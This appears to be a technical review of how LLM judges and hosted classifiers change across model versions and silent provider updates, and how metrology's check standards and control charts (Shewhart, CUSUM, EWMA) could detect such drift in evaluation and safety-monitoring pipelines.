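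A new judge that changes the order may also improve it. Of the six judges, Gemma 4 agreed best with the human reviewers' soundness scores, with a rank correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A team that switched to Gemma 4 would have had a better judge but couldn't have compared its new scores with last month's.

### Are newer judges stricter?

The Qwen result is enough to show that a newer judge is not always stricter. Among hosted models judging the same kind of proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the pool, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than V4 Flash on the reference set. The DeepSeek models are two tiers of one generation, so that pair shows the effect of switching to a more capable judge rather than a more recent one.

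Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found much more support for the rule. Guo had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, on a four-point scale where 3 and 4 are accept ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 gave accept ratings to 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers, while Opus 5.5 gave them to only 10%. Ninety-five papers changed from accept to reject, and none changed the other way.

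Guo also compared consecutive generations on a smaller sample of up to 24 papers. Six of the eleven upgrades lowered the share of papers accepted by 25 to 71 percentage points, and the other five changed it by no more than 12. Chance can't explain the large drops, because rerunning the oldest and newest Opus and Gemini models changed the verdict on between one and five papers. On this sample, successive Opus versions accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12% of papers, while human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews. Opus went from far more lenient than the human reviewers to clearly stricter. Stating the expected acceptance rate of 30% in the prompt didn't make the versions agree. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

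In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), successive versions of several models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes shifted the average score by more than chance would explain. The table compares these shifts with the results from proposals and papers.

| Version change | Task | Newer judge |
|---|---|---|
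| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | proposals | more lenient by 0.33 SD |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | proposals | possibly stricter, by 0.11 SD |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | proposals | stricter by 0.73 SD |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | papers | accept share from 62% to 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | papers | accept share from 68% to 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | essays | more lenient by 45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | essays | stricter by 133 points |
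| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | essays | stricter by 19 points |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | essays | more lenient by 125 points |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | essays | stricter by 71 points |

Stricter changes are somewhat more common in this list, but the list isn't a random sample of updates. Planning around a trend is risky, since the two consecutive Sonnet updates moved the scale in opposite directions. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 mid-year, its pupils' scores would have fallen by 13% of the scale with no change in their writing.

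Based on two version changes, Zhang and Yang suggest that whether a new judge raises or lowers the average score depends on what the old judge got wrong. Qwen 3.5 had scored clean proposals too low, so a newer version that separated good from bad more sharply raised the average. Gemma 3 had scored flawed proposals too high, so the same kind of improvement lowered it. If they are right, calling a new judge "stricter" or "more lenient" describes the old judge's errors as much as the new judge's scoring.

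In Guo's results, the difference between Opus versions looks mostly like a constant shift in scores, with some change in the order of the papers. When Opus 4.6 and 5.5 estimated where each of 57 papers ranked among all submissions, their estimates correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version.

### Are newer judges better informed?

The gap may also exist because the newer model has more information about the subject or extracts more from the text. If so, giving both versions the same facts should bring their scores closer together.

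Zhang and Yang had a model from outside the judges' families extract short factual statements from each proposal, such as the algorithm it modifies and the datasets it uses. Both versions then scored the proposal with the same statements attached. In the placebo condition, the statements were true of the research field but uninformative about the proposal, for example that reinforcement learning trains agents to make sequences of decisions. The test covered 80 proposals for Qwen and 48 for Gemma. The table shows the size of the gap between the old and new versions, in standard deviations.

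| What the judges received | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring instructions only | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Instructions and real facts | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Instructions and placebo facts | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The real facts closed little of the gap. The placebo, a set of irrelevant facts, closed more, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. Without the placebo, the drop from 0.32 to 0.24 would have looked like evidence that shared information helps. Attaching a block of statements seems to change how these judges score, whatever the statements contain, though this effect was statistically clear only for Qwen.

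The result is narrow because Zhang and Yang deliberately removed evaluative statements, so the fact packets touched on only about 5% of the defects that human reviewers had found. They also tried short lists of defects, which covered about 29%. The lists narrowed the gap for Qwen but hardly changed it for Gemma, and a planned replication on Mistral failed. Facts chosen by an expert might narrow the gap more.

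When the researchers attached to clean proposals a defect list copied from a different proposal, Qwen 3.5 lowered its scores by 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6 by only 0.30. An update can therefore change how much irrelevant but authoritative-looking text affects a judge's scores.

Familiarity with the published papers doesn't explain the Qwen shift either. Qwen 3.6 identified 29% of the proposals it was asked about, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. But it was also more lenient, by 0.29 standard deviations, on proposals from 2026, which came after the models' training data ended.

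A newer judge may still find more faults in the same text. Guo tested this by removing the scores and recommendations from reviews written by Opus 4.6 and 5.5, then having each version rate both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. Replacing the older critique with the newer one lowered the accept share by 35 points, averaged over the two raters. The drop was just as large when GPT-6.1 Sol rated the critiques, and 24 points remained after the critiques were rewritten to keep the technical content and remove the evaluative wording.

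The rewritten critiques from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 from Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses listed for 30 papers and found support in the text for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. So the problems the newer judge listed were mostly real, but a longer list of true criticisms leads to a lower score even if many are minor.

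This is a problem for Zhang and Yang's formula, which assumes that both versions assess each criterion alike. Their own follow-up also casts doubt on that assumption. They had another model compare the two versions' written reasons for proposals whose score had moved by at least one point. The two versions gave essentially the same assessment in 46% of these cases for Qwen, but in only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. No person checked the comparisons, so the percentages are rough. Still, a new version often seems to assess a proposal differently as well as score it differently, and when it does, correcting the score can't restore the old judgment.

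### Similar accuracy, different verdicts

A team might accept a shifted scale if the new judge were reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on four datasets with human labels. Four judges were Qwen3 models ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other four were successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series. On three of the datasets, the judge picks the better of two answers. On the fourth, it gives a grade on a three-level scale.

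The researchers compared each judge with the next in its series on the three paired datasets, for 18 comparisons in all. After correction for the number of tests, only two showed a clear gain, both between the Qwen3 judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a dataset designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% between those two models. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. On PandaLM, a broad set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 judge was 77% accurate and the smallest was 78% accurate.

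An update can change many of a judge model's verdicts without changing its accuracy. The test that Yang and colleagues used compares the number of cases that only the old judge got right with the number that only the new one got right. If an update corrects 100 verdicts out of 1,000 and makes another 100 wrong, accuracy stays the same and the test detects nothing, although a fifth of the verdicts have changed.

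In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) looked for new errors after model upgrades in judges that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, agreement with the human grades improved, but the newer version misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older one had graded correctly.

In one study, updating the judge model helped or hurt depending on the prompt. On queries from 2019, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human grades from 56% to 36% when the prompt asked for the grade directly. When the prompt had the judge first check whether the passage answered a list of questions, agreement rose from 39% to 45%. A published accuracy figure for a new judge is therefore weak evidence of how well it will perform with a team's own prompt.

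Better judges were less biased in Yang and colleagues' tests, but they still showed some bias. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and 14.7% of the newest MiniMax release's. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs didn't help much, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Five votes raised the smallest judge's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 48.2%. Sunkavalli similarly found that averaging repeated essay scores made them more consistent, but on most of the tests they were still less accurate than a second trained human marker's.

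### A fixed judge facing newer answers

Keeping the old judge avoids a change of instrument, but the systems it scores keep developing. Singh, Xu and colleagues studied this form of input drift in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025). They trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a question. The training answers came from older, weaker models, and the test answers came from newer, stronger ones. On Olympiad-style mathematics, the weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%.

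All the judges trained on older answers were less accurate on the newer ones, apparently because they had learned something specific to the older models' answers. Judges trained on the newer answers did better on those than on the older ones, with one exception, so the drop can't be only because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

In Singh and colleagues' study, training judges on newer answers always made them more accurate on those answers, by up to 7.6 percentage points for the largest judge. The retrained judges lost little accuracy on older answers, and some improved. This suggests that a team that retrains its judge on recent output doesn't have to keep the old one to score old systems accurately. The two judges can still disagree about individual cases, which the study didn't measure. The study also used questions with verifiable answers, which most safety judgments lack.

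### What is known about safety judgments

Zhang and Yang's main results concern research proposals, and they transferred poorly to the one other field tested. The same six judges scored 48 pieces of code, half of which contained a bug. The newer Mistral-Small, which had failed on proposals, still distinguished good code from bad, and its most common score made up 31% of the total. However, it was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than the older version. The Qwen update had shifted scores consistently on proposals but produced no clear shift on code. A safety team can't infer from either result how the same update would affect scores for misuse or deception.

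No published study appears to have run successive versions of a general-purpose judge on the same safety transcripts. The closest example is in *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes three successively trained versions of a specialised judge that rates the psychological safety of chatbot conversations. The second version fixed a serious fault in detecting users in crisis, raising agreement with the reference labels from 0.03 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the repair also disrupted how the judge ranked conversations on the safety of the chatbot's advice, where agreement fell to 0.14. The third version raised that figure to 0.33 and kept the improvement in crisis detection. This evidence comes from a single small project that retrained its own model.

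Rewording a judge's prompt can also change its ratings, even when the model stays the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of a judge prompt, all with the same definition of harm, on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge rated six models' responses to 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Depending on the prompt, it classed between 13% and 38% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful. The rate varied most for requests involving copyright, by 40 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for chemical and biological weapons and for cybercrime, and none for harassment. Judges may therefore be more consistent on the cases that matter most to a safety team, at least when only the wording changes.

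*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found a similar pattern in content moderation. Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 mostly assigned the same labels to posts, but Gemini labelled some posts safe that Gemma had labelled as threats or intolerance. A few such disagreements would barely change an overall agreement score, even though they are the cases a moderator would most want to know about.

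Companies already replace the judge models they use for safety monitoring. Anthropic, for example, moved its offline monitor from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. On Guo's smaller sample of conference papers, Opus 4.6 put 82% of the papers on the accept side and Opus 4.8 put 54% there. Nobody outside the company knows whether the two versions' standards for suspicious behaviour differ by as much, or in which direction.

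## Hosted judges and classifiers that change without notice

A team that replaces its own judge model knows when the change happened. Many teams instead send their transcripts to a judge or classifier run by another company, which can change it without telling them.

### Aliases and pinned snapshots

Every request to a hosted model includes the name of the model that should answer. Some names are aliases, which the provider points at whichever version it currently recommends. Others are pinned snapshots, which are supposed to return the same version every time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how DeepSeek moved its alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A team that used this alias for its judge during that period would have changed judges repeatedly without editing its code.

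All nine model providers in one survey offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. A version number in a name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same, either. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to a changelog entry cited in *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026).

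Even when a pinned name always refers to the same model, it normally fixes only the weights. Of the six companies whose documents Facchini examined, four offer pinned names, and only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model under a pinned name will stay the same. That promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. The two studies give examples of what can differ while the weights stay the same.

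| Part of the service | Example |
|---|---|
| Provider's safety filter | Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new filter and unchanged weights |
| Host's content filter | Azure filters GPT-5 content by default, unlike OpenAI's own interface |
| Serving infrastructure | OpenAI changes its configuration a few times a year, which can alter a model's output |
| Numerical format | Together AI serves gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose its format |
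| Decoding settings | Claude Fable 5.1 accepts no temperature setting, so callers depend on the provider's default |

Filters could be a particular problem for safety judges, because the transcripts these judges most need to score are full of harmful content. A stricter filter might block some of these transcripts before they reach the judge.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider adds to each conversation, can also change. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) had Grok 4 score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science, with higher scores meaning more approval. In October 2025, the scores on Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75. The average through the developer interface was 24.8 both times, so the model itself had probably not changed. The paper suggests that the website had a new system prompt, but its evidence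 is a social media post that cites unnamed sources at xAI, the company that develops Grok.

Some changes last only a few days. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), five chatbot configurations scored the same 55 policies twice a day for 30 days. On six days in September (the 18th to the 21st, the 23rd and the 24th), Claude Sonnet 5 mostly reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual, and its scores changed on exactly those days. A team that checked the judge only on Tuesdays would have missed all six. Vasilyev used ordinary chat interfaces, where users can't pin a version, so the result is weak evidence about pinned snapshots.

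Setting the temperature to zero or fixing a random seed only reduces variation within a version and doesn't stop the provider from replacing it. Outsiders also can't confirm which version answered, because the model name in a response comes from the provider. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outside party verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, comes closest to a solution by identifying each deployment with a hash of its contents, so a team can later request exactly the same one.

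### The Perspective toxicity service

The best-documented case of a hosted classifier changing while in use is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, offered no way to pin a version, and said it could not announce every update.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts with the same service. The texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 99,000 sentence openings that its creators had scored with Perspective by September 2020. When the texts were rescored in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic", had fallen 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. Since the texts were identical, the drop came from the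 classifier.

The largest individual changes look like corrections. The score for an opening about an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The score for another, with an obvious swear word, rose from 0.11 to 0.89. Old and new scores can still be incomparable when the new instrument is better, as with Gemma 4 on research proposals.

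HELM, a benchmark that adds new language models as they appear, uses Perspective to score toxicity. Each model writes five continuations of each of the same 1,000 prompts, and the main measure is the share of continuations that count as toxic. When the researchers examined HELM, it had scored its 37 models at different times and kept the original results, so its ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective.

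In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations from all 37 models. The toxic share changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. In this ranking, where first place is the least toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd as its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped three places because other models' shares fell while its own stayed at 10.1%.

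That was the largest change in the toxic share, at only 1.7 percentage points. It moved text-curie-001 so far in the ranking because many models in the lower half had nearly equal scores. The least toxic models mostly kept their places, so the update mattered more for comparing two middling models than for finding the safest one.

Research papers had the same problem when they copied older results instead of rescoring them. One paper on UDDIA, a method for making a language model's output less toxic, took its figures for competing methods from an earlier publication. The main figure for UDDIA was the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Only months after publication, rescoring the same continuations lowered that figure from 33.2% to 23.6%. The competing methods' figures also fell, by enough to shrink UDDIA's advantage. Pozzobon and colleagues found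 no announcement that would explain such a large change.

Nobody will be able to repeat this kind of rescoring after 31 December 2026, Perspective's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. The team also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers of a replacement can score the same texts to compare the two scales, but they can't find out how Perspective would have scored a new model's output.

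### OpenAI's moderation scores

OpenAI's moderation service works similarly and is still running. For each text or image, it returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, such as violence or harassment. A company can use OpenAI's flags or set its own thresholds on the scores.

As of November 2026, OpenAI says in its moderation guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that policies built on the category scores "may need recalibration over time". The guide's examples use the model alias "omni-moderation-latest". A customer who copies them and blocks everything with a violence score above 0.8, for example, is applying a fixed threshold to scores from a model that OpenAI plans to keep changing.

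This is more warning than Perspective's users usually got, but the guide gives no dates for the upgrades and no estimate of how far scores might move, so customers have to work out when to recalibrate. Customers who use OpenAI's own flags don't have to choose a threshold, but an upgrade can also change which content gets flagged.

### Do pinned snapshots stay the same?

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted model endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. They compared each set of 24 consecutive readings with the next 24 and flagged only jumps that were large both in absolute terms and relative to the endpoint's usual variation.

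The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be especially stable because the weights are public. The researchers asked some hosts about earlier suspected changes. Two said they couldn't share details, and one of those added that it makes changes regularly.

None of the suspected changes affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is moderately good evidence that OpenAI's models were stable over that period, although the strict cut-off could have missed small changes. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. And a change in the probabilities after "x" might not change a judge's verdicts.

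Facchini tested verdicts directly by asking the snapshot "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" how much to invest in a startup. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini sent 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated them unchanged a year later. The extra investment for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a preference for French over White American names disappeared. A third run five weeks later gave 0.38 for elite universities, which suggests that the first drop was more than ordinary variation between runs.

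The pattern across all nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the stricter test that allows for the small number of founder names, so the evidence is for a change in the overall pattern. The 2025 records also do not include the model name the service returned. Facchini therefore claims only that the same model name gave different results, and leaves open whether OpenAI changed the weights or the way it served them.

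A more dramatic reversal comes from Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, who studied an AI agent that learns from a judge's verdicts. The agent picks one of 11 prompting strategies at random, according to their current weights, and the judge compares the resulting answer with one from a fixed baseline strategy. A win raises the chosen strategy's weight and a loss lowers it. Liu trained the agent on one type of task, $B$, with and without earlier training on another type, $A$, and measured how much the earlier training changed the final weights $w$:

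$$\gamma_{A\to B}=\frac{\lVert w_{A\to B}-w_B\rVert}{\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

In May 2026, eight runs with the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" as judge gave an average $\gamma$ of 1.18 for text tasks followed by visual ones, and no run was below 0.73. In June, eight runs of the same protocol all gave zero. Whether a paper reported a strong effect or none would have depended on which month's runs it used. Liu concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation.

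This is an inference, and a fault between the judge and the agent would explain the zeros better. Because the agent chooses strategies at random, even a judge that answered at random would leave different weights after each round of training. In Liu's baseline test, a random judge did produce clearly unequal weights. The simplest explanation for getting zero every time is that the weights never changed, which could happen if the requests failed or the program couldn't read the judge's replies. In a separate test with GPT-4o, Liu found equal weights for all strategies and zero accuracy, and excluded that result as a data artifact.

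The access route may also have caused the change. Liu reached GPT-4o through a proxy service called api2d, which could have passed the June requests to a different model. On 27 June, Liu repeated the test through another service, DMXAPI, using the same snapshot name, and found a strong effect in all five runs, averaging 1.25. A lasting update by OpenAI should have affected both routes. Liu describes DMXAPI as the official interface in one passage, but writes in another that nobody had attempted a replication on the official interface.

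The remedy depends on the cause. If OpenAI had changed the model, the team would need to recalibrate or replace its judge, but if the proxy or the program was at fault, the judge's standard may not have changed.

### When a laboratory audits its own models

A laboratory that uses its own model as a judge can decide when to change it, but it still has to make results from different years comparable. One way is to put old and new models through the same audit, which avoids comparing scores from different judges. Anthropic did this in a pilot of Petri, its open-source tool for behavioural audits of the kind it runs on its own models. It tested 14 models on the same 111 scenarios, including older models such as Claude Opus 3 and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

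Scores from different system cards are harder to compare. Anthropic ran such audits for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card before Claude Mythos 5, the judge for the Fable 5.1 card, existed. A difference between the two cards' scores could therefore come from the judge as well as the models.

Changing the investigator model can affect the results too. The investigator adapts its messages to the replies it gets, so a different one would hold different conversations with the model being tested. The laboratory can compare a new judge with the old one by rescoring stored transcripts, but to measure the effect of a new investigator, it has to run the older models through new conversations.

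Anthropic can do this for its own models because it has committed to preserving their weights for as long as the company exists. Outside auditors depend on which models providers continue to serve. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down the GPT-4.1 snapshot that Facchini tested, with three months' notice, although its stated policy for such models is six months.

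## Reference standards and control charts from sensor calibration

A team that gets no notice of an update can still detect one by repeatedly scoring the same cases. Calibration laboratories check balances, thermometers and voltmeters the same way, with explicit rules for how often to measure and how large a change should count.

### Check standards

A check standard is something a laboratory measures on a schedule to monitor its own measuring process. According to *Measurement Process Characterization*, a chapter of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, it must be stable, always available, and close in material and shape to what the laboratory ordinarily measures. A laboratory that measures silicon wafers should use a wafer, preferably one from its own workload. Similarly, a judge model can be checked with a reference set of stored transcripts like the ones it normally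 scores, and a probe with a set of stored prompts.

The laboratory has to measure the check standard the same way it measures everything else. If customers get the average of two readings taken five minutes apart, the check value must be the same kind of average. NIST also advises keeping one row of data per measurement, with the date, instrument, operator and conditions. For a judge model, each row would contain the prompt, the decoding settings, the access route and the model name returned by the service. Facchini's 2025 records for GPT-4.1 did not include the returned model name.

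Readings taken within minutes of each other differ a little, and daily averages differ too, often by more. NIST therefore warns against setting alarm limits from short-term variation. If a judge model's average score on a reference set was 5.98, 6.00 and 6.02 in three runs within an hour but ranged from 5.8 to 6.2 over a month, limits based on that hour would raise an alarm on most days.

Measuring the long-term scatter takes time. The handbook calls for at least 100 check values before a laboratory settles on a baseline. For mass laboratories, NIST (2019) accepts seven values to start a chart and prefers twelve or more, each from a different day, but requires 25 to 30 for statistical conclusions. DeepSeek's alias moved to a new release about every two months, so a judge model called through it could change before a team had collected 100 daily readings.

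A lasting change in the readings may have a cause other than the instrument. NIST's *How are bias and variability controlled?* lists several possible causes, including damage to the check standard, a change in the reference standards behind it, and a change in procedure. Damage is easier to rule out for teams that monitor AI systems with a stored text as the check standard, because text doesn't wear or collect dirt, and a checksum can confirm that it hasn't changed. The text's label can still become outdated, and the procedure can change.

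### Three control charts

A control chart plots the check values over time and has limits beyond which someone must investigate. If $x_t$ is reading number $t$, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and long-term standard deviation of the baseline readings, the standardised reading is

$$z_t=\frac{x_t-\mu_0}{\sigma}$$

The Shewhart chart uses only the latest reading and raises an alarm when $|z_t|>3$. NIST puts the false-alarm rate at roughly 1% of readings. If the readings are exactly normally distributed, the rate is 0.27%, or one in 370.

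The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up deviations, so that several small ones in the same direction eventually raise an alarm. It keeps one sum for rises and one for falls:

$$C_t^+=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}^+ + z_t-k),\qquad C_t^-=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}^- - z_t-k)$$

Both sums start at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting $k$ each time pulls the sums back towards zero while the process is stable. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best $k$ is half the shift the laboratory wants to catch, because the chart then detects that shift soonest on average of all charts with the same false-alarm rate. Common settings are $k=0.5$ and $h=5$.

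The EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart averages all readings but gives older ones less and less weight:

$$E_t=\lambda z_t+(1-\lambda)E_{t-1},\qquad E_0=0$$

The alarm sounds when $|E_t|$ exceeds

$$L\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]}$$

where $L$ is usually close to 3. The bracket makes the limit narrower for the first few readings and soon approaches 1. NIST suggests a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2 to 0.3 for catching small changes. With $\lambda=0.2$ and $L=3$, the limit settles at $3\sqrt{0.2/1.8}$, which is exactly 1.

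If the instrument jumps by 1.5 standard deviations and stays there, each later reading has a $1-\Phi(1.5)$, or 6.7%, chance of passing the upper limit on a Shewhart chart, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The chance of passing the lower limit is negligible, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.067, or about 15 readings. On the EWMA chart, the expected value after $n$ shifted readings is $1.5(1-0.8^n)$.

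| Readings since the jump | Chance that Shewhart has raised an alarm | Expected EWMA (limit 1) | Expected CUSUM (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.54 | 2 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.73 | 3 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.89 | 4 |
| 5 | 29% | 1.01 | 5 |
| 6 | 34% | 1.11 | 6 |

The expected EWMA passes its limit at the fifth reading. The expected CUSUM passes its limit at the sixth, assuming the sum was at zero when the jump came. Actual readings scatter around these values, so an alarm can come earlier or later.

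*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average waits before an alarm for other shifts, with the EWMA chart's $L$ set to 2.938 so that its false-alarm rate matches the CUSUM's.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

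The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large jumps and much slower for small ones, so some laboratories run it alongside a CUSUM.

NIST's *Monitoring bias and long-term variability* plots one laboratory's measurements of a kilogram check standard on a Shewhart chart and an EWMA chart. Both charts had three-sigma limits based on readings from before 1985. After 1985 the readings shifted slightly. Only a few points crossed the Shewhart limits, and the shift was noticeable only from the whole plot, but the EWMA crossed its limits repeatedly after 1986. NIST mentions damage to a reference standard, or a change in its value, as a possible cause.

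### Charting a probe or a judge

A probe hardly needs a control chart, because it gives the same text nearly the same score every time as long as the weights don't change. In Shire and Kim's tests, even using a different type of graphics processor made almost no difference to the scores. Rescoring the reference set once, straight after an update, is therefore enough to show how far the scores have moved, without waiting for a pattern to build up over five readings.

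Charts are more useful for hosted judges, which vary from run to run and change without notice. A larger reference set makes a chart react faster, because $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the set's average score. If a single transcript's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the average over 25 transcripts has one of 0.1. If the judge becomes 0.15 points more lenient, the average shifts by 1.5 standard deviations, and a Shewhart chart takes about 15 readings to show it. With 100 transcripts, the same change is 3 standard deviations and takes about two readings.

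That gain disappears if something moves all the scores together. Suppose the provider's serving set-up also shifts the whole set by a random amount each day, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The average over 100 transcripts then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.1^2}$, or 0.11, and the change in leniency is only 1.3 standard deviations. Adding transcripts can't raise this above 1.5, so the team would need readings from more days.

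A laboratory balance measures only mass, so one chart of its bias covers most of what can go wrong. A safety judge may have to recognise twenty kinds of harm, and its average score can stay level while it becomes stricter on some criteria and more lenient on others. This happened when Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3 as a judge of research proposals, and a chart of the average score would probably have missed the change.

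Charting each kind of harm separately increases the number of false alarms. Twenty independent daily charts with limits at three standard deviations produce a false alarm about every 19 days. Widening the limits to 3.8 standard deviations reduces this to about one a year, but a jump of 1.5 standard deviations in one category then takes nearly 100 readings to detect instead of 15. For reference sets, an alternative to charts is betting tests, which remain valid however often someone checks the results.

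Laboratories also chart short-term scatter. NIST sets only an upper limit on this chart, because a deteriorating balance gives more scattered readings. That rule can mislead when applied to judge models. The newer Mistral-Small judge would have looked very precise because it gave 93% of proposals the same score. A reference set for a judge therefore needs both clean and flawed cases, so that the team can chart the gap between their scores. If the gap closes, the judge has stopped distinguishing them, whatever its average score or scatter.

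### Tracing the labels to a better source

Stable readings of a check standard show that an instrument hasn't drifted, but the instrument may have been wrong from the start. To rule this out, a laboratory needs a reference value from a more accurate source. JCGM's *metrological traceability* defines a traceable result as one connected to a reference by a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty. The laboratory must also record when the reference was used. For a full evaluation of bias, NIST (2019) recommends that an accredited outside laboratory supply the check standard's value.

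A judge's chain might run from its verdicts to labels by trained annotators, and from those to decisions by an expert panel that applies a written policy. Each link introduces some disagreement. If the judge agrees with the annotators on 95% of yes-or-no cases, and the annotators agree with the panel on 92%, the judge's agreement with the panel could be anywhere from 87% to 97%. It is at the low end if the judge and the annotators err on different cases, and near the high end if the judge's disagreements with the annotators mostly correct their mistakes. A team that reports only the 95% leaves out the disagreement between the annotators and the panel.

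This chain leads back to a group's decision about which answers are safe and which are harmful, rather than to a physical constant such as the Planck constant, whose fixed value has defined the kilogram since 2019. NIST also allows a reference base set by agreement among laboratories, which is closer to a safety team's situation. JCGM notes that even a perfectly traceable result may be too uncertain for its purpose or contain mistakes.

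Reference laboratories also send a client an object without revealing its value, and the client measures it as a blind sample. An outside auditor could easily test a monitor the same way by mixing labelled transcripts into its ordinary traffic. Neither the team nor the judge's provider could then give the test cases special treatment.

### How often to check

A single calibration describes the instrument on the day it was done. According to NIST's *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019), a calibration programme is incomplete without a way to set the interval between calibrations, because measuring processes often deteriorate with time or use. No single interval suits every instrument, and NIST's *Recommended Calibration Interval* states that the agency generally neither requires nor recommends one.

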